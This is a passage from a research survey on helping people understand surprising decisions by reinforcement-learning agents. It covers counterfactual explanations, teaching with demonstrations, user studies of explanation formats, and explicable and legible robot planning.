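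For the delivery robot, we can work out such changes by hand. With everything else unchanged, the robot would take the direct route if the chance of a fall there were below 6%, because 4 + 0.06 × 100 = 10. It would also take that route if the penalty for a fall were less than about 57 moves. Someone who thinks the stairs are harmless can learn from the first answer that the robot's estimate of the risk must be above 6%. The second answer is more informative for someone who already knows the risk but thinks a fall is a minor matter.

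Such an answer can also help people who can't change the robot but can change the building. If the observer learns that a gate across the stairs would be enough, they can install one. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) has the related aim of helping non-experts identify which features of an agent's surroundings led to an unexpected action.

The smallest change is sometimes impossible to make. The robot would also head straight for the room if it were already on the far side of the stairs, which is only a few squares away on a map. But the robot could get there quickly only by going past the stairs, so this answer doesn't address the person's question. A method that searches for the smallest change therefore also has to check whether the agent could reach the new situation and whether the change is relevant to why the person asked.

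## Can people learn a surprising policy from examples?

A good answer to "why not past the stairs?" explains one choice, but the person may have to ask again the next time the delivery robot does something odd. Someone who knew how the robot weighs extra distance against risk could predict many of its choices without asking. People infer an agent's goal from its actions by inverse planning, and they can infer its penalties and rewards in much the same way. The robot can help by choosing which actions to show them. Researchers check what people have learned with a *prediction test*, in which people predict what the agent will do in a new situation.

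### What one detour rules out

In the mud example from Lee and colleagues, a robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud but drives through it when avoiding it would take four extra steps. If m is the mud penalty measured in steps, the detour shows that m ≥ 2, and the drive through mud shows that m ≤ 4.

The researchers' teaching methods rest on a general version of this reasoning. The reward for a route is a weighted sum of *features*, such as the number of steps and the number of mud patches. If μ lists a route's features and w lists the weights, the total reward is w · μ. A demonstration is consistent with the weights w if no other route would have scored higher:

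w · μ(route taken) ≥ w · μ(alternative), for every alternative

The set of all weights that meet this condition is called the demonstration's *behaviour equivalence class*, because a robot with any of these weights could have behaved the same way. The smaller the set, the more the demonstration reveals about the robot's weights.

Only the ratio between the weights affects behaviour, since doubling all of them changes nothing. The researchers therefore fix the overall length of the list of weights. With two features, the possible weights then form a circle, and each demonstration leaves an arc of it:

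| What the person has seen | Possible mud penalty, in steps | Remaining arc |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but assumes that steps cost something | Any, even a bonus | 180° |
| The two-step detour | 2 or more | 27° |
| The two-step detour and the drive through mud | 2 to 4 | 13° |

The same reasoning works in the corridor. An observer who knows how likely a fall is on each route can conclude from the ten-move detour that the robot counts a fall as at least 67 moves, because otherwise it would have taken the middle route. If building work made the detour 12 moves long, the robot would switch to the middle route, and the observer could conclude that it counts a fall as at most 133 moves. People therefore need to see a risk the robot accepts, as well as one it avoids, to learn how cautious it is.

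But the observer can only work this out if they know the chances of a fall, because the method assumes they know everything about the situation except the weights. Demonstrations are therefore better suited to resolving a disagreement about the weights than to supplying a missing fact.

### From easy examples to hard ones

An earlier algorithm by Brown and Niekum, Set Cover Optimal Teaching, looks for the fewest demonstrations that narrow the weights as far as possible. This is ideal for a learner who draws every available conclusion from each example. In 2021, Lee, Admoni and Simmons, in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that people would need easier examples first. Their program works as follows:

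1. It measures the set of consistent weights for every possible demonstration. In their delivery game there were 25,600.
2. It sorts the demonstrations into six groups by the size of this set and picks examples from every other group.
3. It shows the least informative examples first and ends with the ones that Brown and Niekum's algorithm would choose.

When several examples are equally informative, the program picks one that resembles the previous example and has little clutter. People can more easily see why the robot took a different route if the only change is one extra mud patch.

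Lee and colleagues tested the program with 162 people in two online experiments. Each participant learned three simple grid games. In one, a robot delivered a package and avoided mud if the detour was short enough. In another, it chose between two goals with different rewards, and in the third it could pick up a skateboard that reduced the penalty for each later move. Coloured shapes stood for the mud and other objects, so participants couldn't rely on what they knew about real mud. They knew which features mattered and had to work out the weights. After watching the demonstrations, they drew the route they thought was best in six new situations per game.

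The first experiment, with 54 people, compared demonstrations with low, medium and maximum information. Participants found the best route 67%, 65% and 61% of the time, respectively, which is not a significant difference. They also rated the maximum-information demonstrations as the least informative.

In the second experiment, 108 people saw five demonstrations per game. Those who saw them in order of rising difficulty did no better than those who saw them in reverse. A third group, which saw only highly informative examples, did equally well overall and better on the hardest questions (46% correct, against 34% for rising difficulty). How the examples looked mattered more. On the hardest questions, people were right 45% of the time after seeing similar, uncluttered examples and 31% after seeing dissimilar, cluttered ones.

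Participants had particular trouble with games in which the robot quit at once because finishing the task would lose it more than it gained. In *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, a doctoral thesis that brings this work together, Lee (2024) suggests that people try to work out how the robot will complete its task without considering whether it should. The later experiments removed the option to quit.

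### Choosing examples that surprise the learner

The 2021 program rated every demonstration as if the learner knew nothing, so by its measure, a repeat of the same example would teach as much as the first showing. In 2022, Lee and colleagues took the learner's current beliefs into account. Their new program keeps track of the weights that the learner might still consider possible, and repeats these steps:

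1. Draw a sample of those weights. For each one, work out the route that a person who believed in it would expect.
2. Compare the expected routes with the robot's actual route in every possible demonstration.
3. Show the demonstration that would rule out the largest share of the learner's remaining possibilities, then update the list.

The routes in step 1 are the learner's likely foils. The 2021 program instead used alternatives in which the robot takes one different action and then continues as usual. Some of these make little sense to a person. For example, the robot might avoid some mud and then drive through it later, which it would not do under any of the weights in that game.

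The same idea gives a measure of how hard a behaviour is to predict. The prediction is harder when fewer of the weights that the learner still considers possible lead to the correct answer.

Suppose someone has seen only the two-step detour and has to predict what the robot will do when going round the mud takes four extra steps. It will drive through. If these are the only two routes, any mud penalty up to 4 gives this answer. That covers 166 of the original 180 degrees, so the 2021 measure would rate the question as easy. But this person has already ruled out penalties below 2, and only 13 of the remaining 27 degrees give the right answer. Seeing the detour has therefore made this question harder for them, even though what they learned about mud is true.

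In a study with 216 people, the measure predicted difficulty well. Participants found the best route in 86% of the easy situations, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones, and they were less confident in harder ones. But the study did not measure each person's beliefs. The difficulty ratings were based on the assumption that everyone had learned only whether each feature was good or bad.

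The study also compared the new way of choosing demonstrations with the one from 2021. Half of the participants in each group saw examples that introduced the features gradually, for instance the trade-off between mud and steps, then between recharging and steps, then among all three. The study used the delivery game, the skateboard game, and a new game with two kinds of penalty tile.

| How the program chose demonstrations | Easy questions correct | Hard questions correct |
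|---|---|---|
| 2021 method | 91% | 39% |
| 2021 method, features introduced gradually | 88% | 35% |
| Based on expectations | 75% | 42% |
| Based on expectations, features introduced gradually | 91% | 45% |

Overall, the new method made no significant difference. It raised average performance on hard questions from 37% to 44% but lowered it on easy ones from 90% to 83%. By the end, the demonstrations in all four groups had narrowed down the weights equally, so a perfect reasoner would have done equally well in any group.

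Lee and colleagues suggest that the early examples were too far from what people expected. The program looked for very informative demonstrations even at the start, so people may have missed the basic points that the easy questions tested. The table supports this, since the drop on easy questions appears only in the group that was shown all the features at once.

The thesis adds that the examples relevant to hard questions came late in the sequence, so people may just have remembered and copied them. This would explain how someone could answer hard questions correctly and still fail easy ones. Some participants in the 2021 experiments had described memorising patterns of movement. Someone who learns this way may predict the robot well in familiar surroundings without knowing what it is trading off.

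People rated the new method, which chose surprising examples, as requiring more mental effort. When Lee later analysed the games separately, the method's effect on test scores was significant only in the skateboard game. There, it raised scores on hard questions from 27% to 49% but lowered scores on easy ones from 77% to 59%.

### Why the skateboard is hard

People can often predict how the robot will deal with a mud patch by comparing the ways past it, but to predict whether it will fetch the skateboard, they have to compare complete routes. In the version of the game used in Lee's later experiments, an ordinary move carries a penalty of 1 and a move with the skateboard carries a penalty of 0.175.

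Suppose the goal is six moves away. The skateboard is three moves from the robot and seven from the goal, and picking it up takes one move. Fetching it costs 3 + 1 + 7 × 0.175, or about 5.2, so the robot makes the detour. If the skateboard is one square further from both the robot and the goal, the cost becomes 4 + 1 + 8 × 0.175 = 6.4, and the robot walks straight to the goal. Someone who has learned that the robot tends to fetch the skateboard will predict the second case wrongly.

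The recharge station in the delivery game involves a simpler trade-off. Recharging is worth 3.5 steps, so the robot makes a two-step detour for it but not a four-step one.

### Testing people along the way

A fixed series of examples can't help a learner who has misunderstood one of them. In his thesis, Lee describes a program that tests people during the lesson and responds to their mistakes. The 2022 version ruled out beliefs permanently, so it couldn't represent a learner who still held one of them. The new program keeps a large collection of beliefs the learner might hold, each with a probability. It updates these probabilities after each demonstration or answer, and adds new possible beliefs if an answer is very unexpected.

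Lee compared three ways of teaching with 206 people, in the delivery and skateboard games:

- **Demonstrations only.** People watched a prepared series of examples.
- **Tests with corrections.** People also took a test after each lesson and saw the correct route if they were wrong.
- **Full teaching.** After a mistake, people also received a new demonstration aimed at it, followed by further tests until they answered correctly.

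The groups received the same typical number of demonstrations and tests. Lee measured *regret*, the reward a person's predicted route would lose compared with the robot's. Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations only, 0.29 with tests and corrections, and 0.24 with full teaching, which is 43% lower than with demonstrations only. The share of exactly correct routes did not differ significantly, so the evidence that full teaching made people's mistakes smaller is stronger than the evidence that it made them rarer.

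Full teaching did not make learning feel easier. One participant wrote, "Each time I thought I understood the best strategy I was proved wrong." At the end, Lee asked people to estimate the weights. Even after full teaching, 28 of 68 people in the delivery game got the signs wrong, for example by treating a penalty as a reward. Reconstructing the robot's reasoning would require knowing at least the signs, so some people probably predicted its behaviour by other means.

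### Showing the weights instead

A simpler approach is to tell people the weights. In an experiment by Sanneman and Shah that Lee discusses, this worked better than demonstrations. But they chose their demonstrations with a different method, which picks situations where the best and worst actions have very different Q-values, so Lee ran another comparison with his own teaching program. One group saw only the numerical weights, which stayed on the screen during the tests, and another received both the weights and full teaching. The figures for full teaching alone are identical to those in the previous experiment, so Lee appears to have reused that group.

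| What people received | Regret, delivery | Regret, skateboard | Self-rated understanding, skateboard (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.21 | 0.62 | 3.6 |
| Tests with corrections | 0.16 | 0.41 | 3.1 |
| Full teaching | 0.16 | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| Weights only | 0.25 | 1.07 | 4.3 |
| Weights and full teaching | 0.12 | 0.32 | 4.0 |

The regret columns use different scales because Lee adjusted the weights in each game to the same overall length. One step is worth about 0.21 in the delivery game and 0.72 in the skateboard game, so the figures can be compared only within a column.

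In the skateboard game, people who saw only the weights had more than three times the regret of those who received full teaching, yet they rated their own understanding higher than any other group did. They gave these ratings before the tests, when they had no evidence that they had misunderstood. Someone who knows that a move with the skateboard carries a penalty of 0.175 still has to add up the penalties along the possible routes to predict where the robot will go.

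The comparison is somewhat biased towards teaching, because people in the teaching groups had also practised predicting routes, while those who saw only the weights went straight to the tests. Some of the difference may therefore come from practice rather than from the content of the examples. Adding the weights to full teaching did not significantly reduce regret, but it raised people's ratings of their understanding and attention.

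### Learning from wrong examples

All the demonstrations so far showed the robot behaving correctly. In mathematics lessons, pupils sometimes remember a method better if they also have to find and correct mistakes. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tried this with people learning robot policies, using the delivery and skateboard games and a fixed series of lessons from Lee's work.

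Narayan divided 39 people into three groups, which saw the same demonstrations and practised on the same situations. The control group predicted the robot's route. The self-explanation group predicted it and wrote down their reasoning. The erroneous-example group saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, then gave and explained the correct one. Anyone who answered incorrectly saw the robot's actual route next to their own.

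The wrong routes came from common mistakes by participants in the earlier research. For instance, many had expected the robot to cut through mud on its way to the package, when it went round. Someone would predict this if they thought the penalty for mud was smaller than the penalty for two steps, so these participants had missed the lower limit on the mud penalty that a single two-step detour is meant to teach.

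Everyone took a prediction test straight after the lessons, and 30 people returned 24 to 36 hours later for a second one. Neither self-explanation nor wrong examples significantly affected performance on either test. Between the two tests, average scores rose slightly in the self-explanation and wrong-example groups and fell in the control group. In the abstract, Narayan takes this as a sign that the two techniques help people remember a policy. But the changes did not differ significantly between groups either, and only eight people from the self-explanation group returned. Narayan estimates that a proper study would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

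Performance depended more clearly on the game. In the immediate test, people predicted significantly fewer routes correctly in the skateboard game than in the delivery game. A day later this difference was no longer significant, but people still lost significantly more reward through mistakes in the skateboard game. The results don't separate mistakes about fetching the skateboard from other mistakes in that game.

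Most participants who had to write explanations usually referred to costs and rewards. One, for example, decided that a detour to the recharge station was too long to be worth it. These participants tended to predict the robot's behaviour better than those who mostly copied earlier examples or restated the goal. However, people who are good at such games may also be more likely to think in terms of costs, so this doesn't show that teaching others to reason this way would help them.

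### Teaching chess grandmasters

The participants in these experiments were beginners who had to learn what coloured shapes were worth. A chess grandmaster puzzled by a program's move already knows the rules, the goal and every piece on the board, but doesn't understand why the move is good. The reason may depend on consequences nobody can fully work out during a game.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, studied whether people can learn from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They developed a method for extracting new chess concepts from the program and selected positions that illustrate them. Four top grandmasters studied these concepts, and all improved at solving the positions. The researchers conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people lack, and that people can learn it.

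The result shows that examples can teach unfamiliar ideas even when nobody can reduce those ideas to a few weights. The study had only four participants, so it gives little evidence of how large or reliable the benefit is. They were also among the strongest players in the world, and could use years of experience to see what an unusual move achieves. Someone new to the delivery robot has no such experience, and may learn much less even from many more examples.

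## Where do people still struggle after an explanation?

Even after an explanation, people often can't tell what an agent is trying to do, how it will act in a new place or why it failed, although many feel that they can. Most of the evidence comes from agents that behaved in ordinary ways or made mistakes, but two studies included some behaviour that, like the delivery robot's detour, suited the agent's reward but looked wrong to people.

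### Identifying the goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether explanations help people work out what an agent is after. (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning.) They trained four agents to play the maze game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

- **Eat dots:** a reward for every dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** a reward for every pill, and for every ghost the agent eats while a pill makes this possible.
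- **Survive:** a reward for every moment alive.
- **Lose a life:** a penalty for every moment alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

A hundred people recruited online answered 16 questions about four kinds of explanation, with four questions on each kind. For each question, they saw a moment in the game with an explanation, chose one of the four goals and rated their confidence. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

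| Explanation | What people saw | Correct goal | Answers given confidently | Rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | The agent playing on from a similar moment in its training | 53% | 68% | 3.6 |
| Expected rewards | Text and a chart of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 35% | 45% | 3.0 |
| Next action | A sentence describing its next action | 29% | 55% | 3.5 |
| Saliency map | A picture highlighting what most influenced its next action | 23% | 47% | 3.2 |

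Only the videos helped with every goal. The expected rewards helped almost exclusively with the agent that tried to lose a life, which people identified about half the time. It was the only agent with negative expected rewards, so people could recognise it by the minus signs without understanding how it played. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen that are important to the agent's neural network differ from those that people consider important.

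The agent that tries to lose a life is the closest match to the delivery robot, because it pursues its own reward but appears to make mistakes to anyone who expects normal play. Even with the videos, people identified its goal only about 45% of the time. They mostly thought it was hunting ghosts or trying to survive. When people saw only a sentence about the next action, they answered "survive" or "eat dots" in 255 of 400 cases, whatever the agent was doing. Towers and colleagues think people may prefer to believe an agent has a sensible goal. The comparison with the robot is imperfect because the robot's goal is ordinary and the observer is missing a fact about the stairs.

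Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Participants felt confident or very confident about 859 of their 1,600 answers, and about 38% of those were correct, compared with 31% of the rest. Accuracy clearly rose with confidence only for the videos. With the sentence about the next action, only 21% of very confident answers were correct, which is slightly worse than guessing.

The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how many goals people would have recognised from the game alone. Some participants said the instructions or explanations confused them. The most successful explanation gave no reasons and only showed people more of the agent's behaviour. A video of the delivery robot's whole detour would show that it ends at the room, but not why the robot avoided the stairs.

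### Recognising the agent in a new place

Videos can also mislead people if they show the agent only where it does well. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find a goal in a grid of four connected rooms. The agent always started in the same room during training and usually succeeded from there, but it usually failed when the researchers later tested it from another room.

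Thirty people watched ten videos each. They then saw the agent at the start of a test and had to pick its real behaviour from three possible continuations. Frost and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the ten videos:

| Videos people watched | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random runs from the usual starting room | 4% |
| Runs from that room with the moments when the agent was most decided about its action | 15% |
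| Runs in which a program first steered the agent somewhere new, then let it continue | 36% |

The third method was significantly better than the others, but guessing would give 33%. The two low scores were below that, so these participants must have learned something false. They had never seen the agent in the room where it failed, and one of the wrong video continuations showed an agent that always succeeded. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation probably does well everywhere, which would lead them to pick that video. Some also assumed that the agent would always act the same way in the same situation, although its policy could involve chance.

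In a second task, 57 participants predicted whether an agent would succeed or fail from various starting points. The three groups were right 63%, 64% and 69% of the time, with no significant difference between them. Each agent could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, always answering "fail" would have scored 75%, more than any group did.

These participants expected good behaviour and had to recognise faulty behaviour, which is the opposite of the problem facing observers of the detour. If those observers generalise in the same way, seeing one trip where the robot seems to get lost could make them expect it to get lost elsewhere, but the experiment did not test this. Its figures are also rough, because the first task had ten people per group.

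### Finding the cause of a failure

When an agent fails, an explanation can show what it should have done instead. In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) describe a program that does this for agents trained by reinforcement learning. They tested it on a simulated car on a motorway, which crashed in 247 of 1,000 runs. After a crash, the program searches for a different sequence of the car's last few actions that would have avoided it. It favours sequences with few, small and recent changes, and ones that would still have worked if the other drivers had behaved differently. It found at least one such sequence for 89% of the crashes.

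Gajcin and Dusparic then showed ten crashes with explanations to 60 people in two groups. Both groups learned which earlier action the car could have changed, but only one learned what the car should have done instead. Everyone then saw nine new crashes without explanations and had to find the action to change and say how the car could have avoided the crash.

| What people had learned from | Found the action | Corrected the failure |
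|---|---|---|
| The action and a better alternative | 42.6% | 17.0% |
| The action only | 42.2% | 18.5% |

The extra information made no significant difference. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that the task was too complex for beginners, who had to connect several actions with a later crash. The test was also strict, because only one alternative sequence would have prevented each crash. The study had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether both kinds of explanation helped or neither did.

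These participants were looking for a real mistake, and the detour contains none. Using such a program on the detour could even strengthen the observer's misunderstanding, because the observer would decide what counts as a failure. If the observer defined failure as taking more than eight moves, the program could recommend their foil, the direct route past the stairs, as a correction without mentioning the danger.

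### Predicting ordinary behaviour

Explanations have worked better in tests where people predict what an agent will do next, but small changes in wording or presentation can matter. In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà placed a humanoid robot in the entrance hall of a university building for four days. The robot scored each person it detected, based on how engaged they seemed and on its detection confidence. It greeted the person with the highest score, or nobody in particular if the scores were too low.

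People who came over to use the robot's tablet saw a picture of its latest decision with one of three kinds of text. Some read only what the robot had done. Others also read the reason, for example that it had approached Person A because A was looking at it. A third group read the reason and a counterfactual statement, for example that it would otherwise have approached Person B. Each of the 92 participants then predicted what the robot would do in one new situation with an extra person. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.

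The average scores were 0.06 without a reason, 0.23 with a reason, and 0.03 with a reason and a counterfactual. In the researchers' statistical models, the reason significantly improved predictions, and adding the counterfactual removed that benefit. But each person answered only one question, and the standard deviation in each group was about 0.9. With about 30 people per group, a simple comparison of the averages would show no significant difference. The result therefore suggests that counterfactuals may not help, but it is only weak evidence that they do harm.

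Love and colleagues suggest that the counterfactual could have done harm by giving people too much to read or by giving them a wrong idea of what the robot wanted. If the robot approached Person A but says it would have approached Person C if C had been more engaged, it can sound as if the robot had really wanted to approach C. Similarly, an observer who hears the delivery robot say it would take the stairs if the risk of a fall were below 6% might conclude that it wants to use the stairs and is waiting for a chance.

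The format of an explanation can matter even when its content stays the same. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) tested four formats with 231 people, using the policy of a simulated car on a three-lane motorway. The policy was a short series of yes-or-no tests, so the researchers could show all of it as a tree diagram, text, simplified text or program code. Each participant saw one format. They watched four short clips and predicted the car's next few actions, first without the explanation and then with it.

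People with the tree diagram predicted best, getting an estimated 1.3 more of the four questions right than people with the simplified text and 1.1 more than people with the ordinary text. The simplified text did relatively better among people with little computer science experience.

Showing people what an agent attends to may not help them predict what it will do. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted a Pac-Man agent's moves equally well from plain screenshots and from saliency maps that highlighted objects in the game. The results varied widely between situations, so the maps may help in some.

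None of these prediction studies used behaviour chosen for being correct but surprising. The agents also had only a few actions to choose from, and none was built on a language model. An agent that can write its own messages and programs has many more options, so the success rates may not apply to it.

### Predicting choices that look wrong

The most direct evidence about surprising choices comes from a strategy game in which Anderson and colleagues tested reward bars and saliency maps. The agent controlled a tank that had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points for harm to itself or its allies. The 124 participants predicted each attack before they saw the agent's choice and the explanation for it, so to predict well they had to apply what they had learned from earlier explanations.

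Predictions did not improve over the session. When the agent's choice went against people's intuitions, all four groups did no better than random guessing, with at most 25% correct. Two kinds of choice caused particular trouble:

- **Attacking an enemy of middling strength.** Participants expected the agent to choose the strongest or weakest of several similar enemies. At one such decision, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong. The agent's own health was important here, and the saliency maps showed this better than the bars did.
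- **Attacking elsewhere while an ally was in danger.** In one case, more than three quarters of participants were wrong. They expected the agent to attack an enemy tank that was weak or threatened an ally, but it attacked a fort. Of the few who were right, 68% had seen reward bars, and one explained that destroying a fort earns more points than destroying a tank.

In choices like the attack on the fort, as in the detour, the agent accepts an obvious drawback for a benefit that observers overlook. Reward bars could show this trade-off for a past decision, but most people who had seen them still failed to predict the agent's next decision.

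At four other decisions, at least 75% of people without an explanation predicted correctly, so they hardly needed one. At three decisions, people who had seen both kinds of explanation did worst, while people who had seen neither did best. In one of these cases, people could predict correctly just by guessing that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, but those with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. They also ran out of time more often, 17 times compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

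This is still imperfect evidence about correct behaviour, because Anderson and colleagues report that the agent usually chose well but did not show that each surprising choice was the best one. They also identified the difficult situations by looking at where predictions had failed, so accuracy in those situations is low partly because of how they picked them.

### Describing an agent without being able to predict it

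At the end of the session, participants described how the agent made its decisions. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues gave credit for four basic points, listed in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020): that the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies in preference to allies, and prefers large and healthy targets. Participants who had seen both the bars and the maps gave better descriptions, but they were the worst at predicting some of the agent's decisions. Someone can know an agent's general principles and still be unable to work out what they imply in a particular case.

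The explanations also drew people's attention to different things. Of the 46 people who said that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was close to being destroyed, 10 had seen saliency maps. However, people who saw reward bars reported significantly more mental effort than people who saw only saliency maps.

Only eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the agent greatly overestimated how much it would be penalised for harming allies. During training, the agent sometimes acted at random and hit an ally. Its Q-values included the penalties for these accidents, even though it no longer acted at random after training.

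The highest-scoring description, by a participant with both explanations, linked this flaw to some very odd behaviour. They said the agent attacked the largest enemy base in order to take damage and be destroyed sooner. If the agent survived, it might later have only allies left to attack, and it expected a heavy penalty for that. The behaviour made sense given the agent's Q-values, but those values exaggerated the penalty. An observer therefore needs to know whether an agent's estimates are accurate, as well as how they lead to its choice.

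### Liking, confidence and accuracy

People's reports of how much they like an explanation and how sure they feel often disagree with tests of what they can do with it. In Lee's skateboard game, for example, people who saw only the numerical weights rated their understanding highest but predicted the robot's routes worst.

The motorway studies show a similar gap. In Gajcin and Dusparic's study, people who had learned what the car should have done instead rated the explanations as more useful, more detailed and easier to act on. They also felt more confident that they understood the car, but they were no better at finding or correcting its mistakes. The evidence for the higher ratings is not strong, because the researchers tested eight ratings separately and none of the differences would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. It is clearer that performance did not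 improve, since the two groups' scores were almost identical.

Tambwekar and Gombolay found a stronger contrast between people's ratings and their test results. Participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree diagram, but people with the tree predicted the car's actions better. Nobody saw both formats, so the study doesn't show which one people would choose after trying each.

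First impressions also affected people's feelings more than their understanding. Before the explanation, some participants watched a video in which the car crashed, and the others watched it reach a finish line. The same policy controlled the car in both videos. People who saw the crash had a worse attitude to working with the car, but they predicted its actions just as well.

In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people rated the videos and the sentence about the next action almost equally for understanding, but they identified the agent's goal 53% of the time with the videos and 29% with the sentence. The expected rewards were rated lowest but came second in accuracy. The sentence is easy to read, and people may have mistaken that ease for knowing the agent's goal. Towers and colleagues note that two earlier studies, which used different explanations and tasks, also found that people performed poorly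 but were highly confident.

Prediction tests avoid this problem, but they don't show whether an explanation leads to better decisions. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue that researchers should choose a specific decision and measure how much an explanation improves it. They cite a meta-analysis of studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions people made.

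Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation can't help a perfect reasoner if a program computes it only from the AI's output and information the person already has, because it contains nothing new. It can still help real people, who may have overlooked something or failed to work out what it implies. The observer of the detour, however, doesn't know that the stairs are dangerous, so even a perfect reasoner could benefit from being told. People in the MiniGrid study similarly needed to know which shapes were dangerous.

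The visitor and the caretaker who heard the robot's explanation earlier show why we need to measure what people believe separately from what they decide. Suppose each can let the robot take the detour or order it to take the direct route. The detour has a penalty of 10. The direct route has a penalty of 14 if the stairs are dangerous and 4 if they are safe, so it makes sense to order the direct route only if the person thinks the chance of danger is below 60%.

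| | Belief in the danger | Expected cost of the direct route | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor, before the explanation | 50% | 9 | Order the direct route |
| Visitor, after the explanation | 90% | 13 | Allow the detour |
| Caretaker, before the explanation | 5% | 4.5 | Order the direct route |
| Caretaker, after the explanation | 32% | 7.2 | Order the direct route |

The explanation made the caretaker take the danger of the stairs much more seriously, which would count as progress on a questionnaire about the stairs, but the caretaker would still send the robot past them.

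## Should the agent do what people expect instead?

The delivery robot could avoid having to explain its detour by driving past the stairs, as the observer expects. This is called *explicable planning*. The agent accepts a plan that is worse in its own model so that the plan is best, or close to best, in the observer's. Model reconciliation, by contrast, keeps the plan and corrects the observer's model. *Explicability as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) recommends explicable plans where communication is burdensome or people have little attention to spare.

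### The price of conforming

A simple explicable planner adds two quantities, the plan's real cost and a penalty for how wasteful it looks:

C(π, M_R) + w × [C(π, M_H) − C*(M_H)]

As before, M_R is the robot's model and M_H the observer's. The bracketed term is the extra cost the observer sees, compared with the plan they think is best. The weight w is the real cost the robot will accept to remove one move of apparent waste.

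| Route | Robot's cost | Extra cost the observer sees | Total, w = 0.25 | Total, w = 0.6 | Total, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Middle | 11 | 4 | 12 | 13.4 | 15 |
| Detour | 10 | 6 | 11.5 | 13.6 | 16 |

The detour has the lowest total when w is below 0.5, the middle route between 0.5 and 0.75, and the direct route above 0.75. So when w is above 0.75, the robot accepts a one-in-ten chance of falling because the observer wrongly believes the stairs are safe. The observer learns nothing from these trips, since about nine in ten pass without a fall and seem to confirm the false belief, and after a fall the observer may conclude that the robot is faulty.

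The weighted sum gives some protection because it still includes the robot's own cost. If a fall cost 200 moves instead of 100, the robot would take the direct route only at a weight above 2.5. But at any weight w, the robot will accept up to 6w moves of extra expected cost to take the direct route instead of the detour, and the designer may not have considered what dangers that allows.

### Predictable and legible motion

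Research on robot motion distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion, a distinction that *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) traces to Dragan and colleagues. *Predictable* motion is what someone who already knows the goal would expect, usually the most efficient path. *Legible* motion helps someone who doesn't know the goal work it out early. When a robot arm reaches for one of two adjacent objects, a straight line is predictable but leaves the target unclear until late. An early curve to one side is longer but more legible.

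*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a standard measure of legibility:

Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

This is the observer's average confidence in the true goal during the movement, with f(t) giving more weight to early moments. Suppose two doors stand side by side at the end of a hall, six moves away. If a robot drives down the middle, the observer might be 50% confident in the correct door for five moves and reach 100% only on the last. With equal weights, the robot's legibility is 58%. If it swings towards the correct door on its second move, the trip might take seven moves, with the observer at 50% for the first and 90% for the rest. That raises legibility to 84%.

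Explicable behaviour is closer to predictable motion, since both assume that the observer knows the goal. But explicable planning deals with observers who are wrong about costs or facts. A plan can also be explicable without being predictable. If two routes look equally short to the observer, either will make sense, but the observer can't predict which one the robot will take.

Some evidence supports legible motion. *Legibot* (2024) found that observers in a simulated restaurant could better predict a service robot's destination when it moved legibly. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites studies in which legible motion increased people's trust, comfort and sense of safety. However, *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that exaggerating a motion can make it less predictable. Exaggeration also wouldn't help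 with the detour, because the observer already knew the goal but lacked a fact about the stairs.

### Learning what people expect

A planner needs the observer's model to use the weighted sum. If it doesn't have one, it can learn from people's reactions. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015), people label each action with the tasks it seems to serve, and the labels determine a score for the whole plan. Someone who watches the delivery robot drive away from the room might label those moves "recharging", or find no label that fits.

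Expectations can also change while the robot moves. Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, recalculate at every step what the observer expects, starting from the robot's current position. After three moves of the detour, the robot has seven left. Turning back and taking the direct route would also take seven, so even an observer who doesn't know about the danger would find both options equally good. One move later, the detour looks better, so the opening moves cause most of the surprise.

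Labels for separate actions suit planners with a short list of actions, but a car steers continuously on roads that may be slippery. Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Explicable Policy Search*, extended explicable planning to continuous and uncertain settings. Their program looks for the policy that maximises

expected reward − λ × D_KL(p_A ‖ p_H)

Here p_A is the probability of each course of events under the agent's policy, and p_H is the probability the observer assigns to it. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution is from the second, and is zero if they match. The weight λ has the same role as w.

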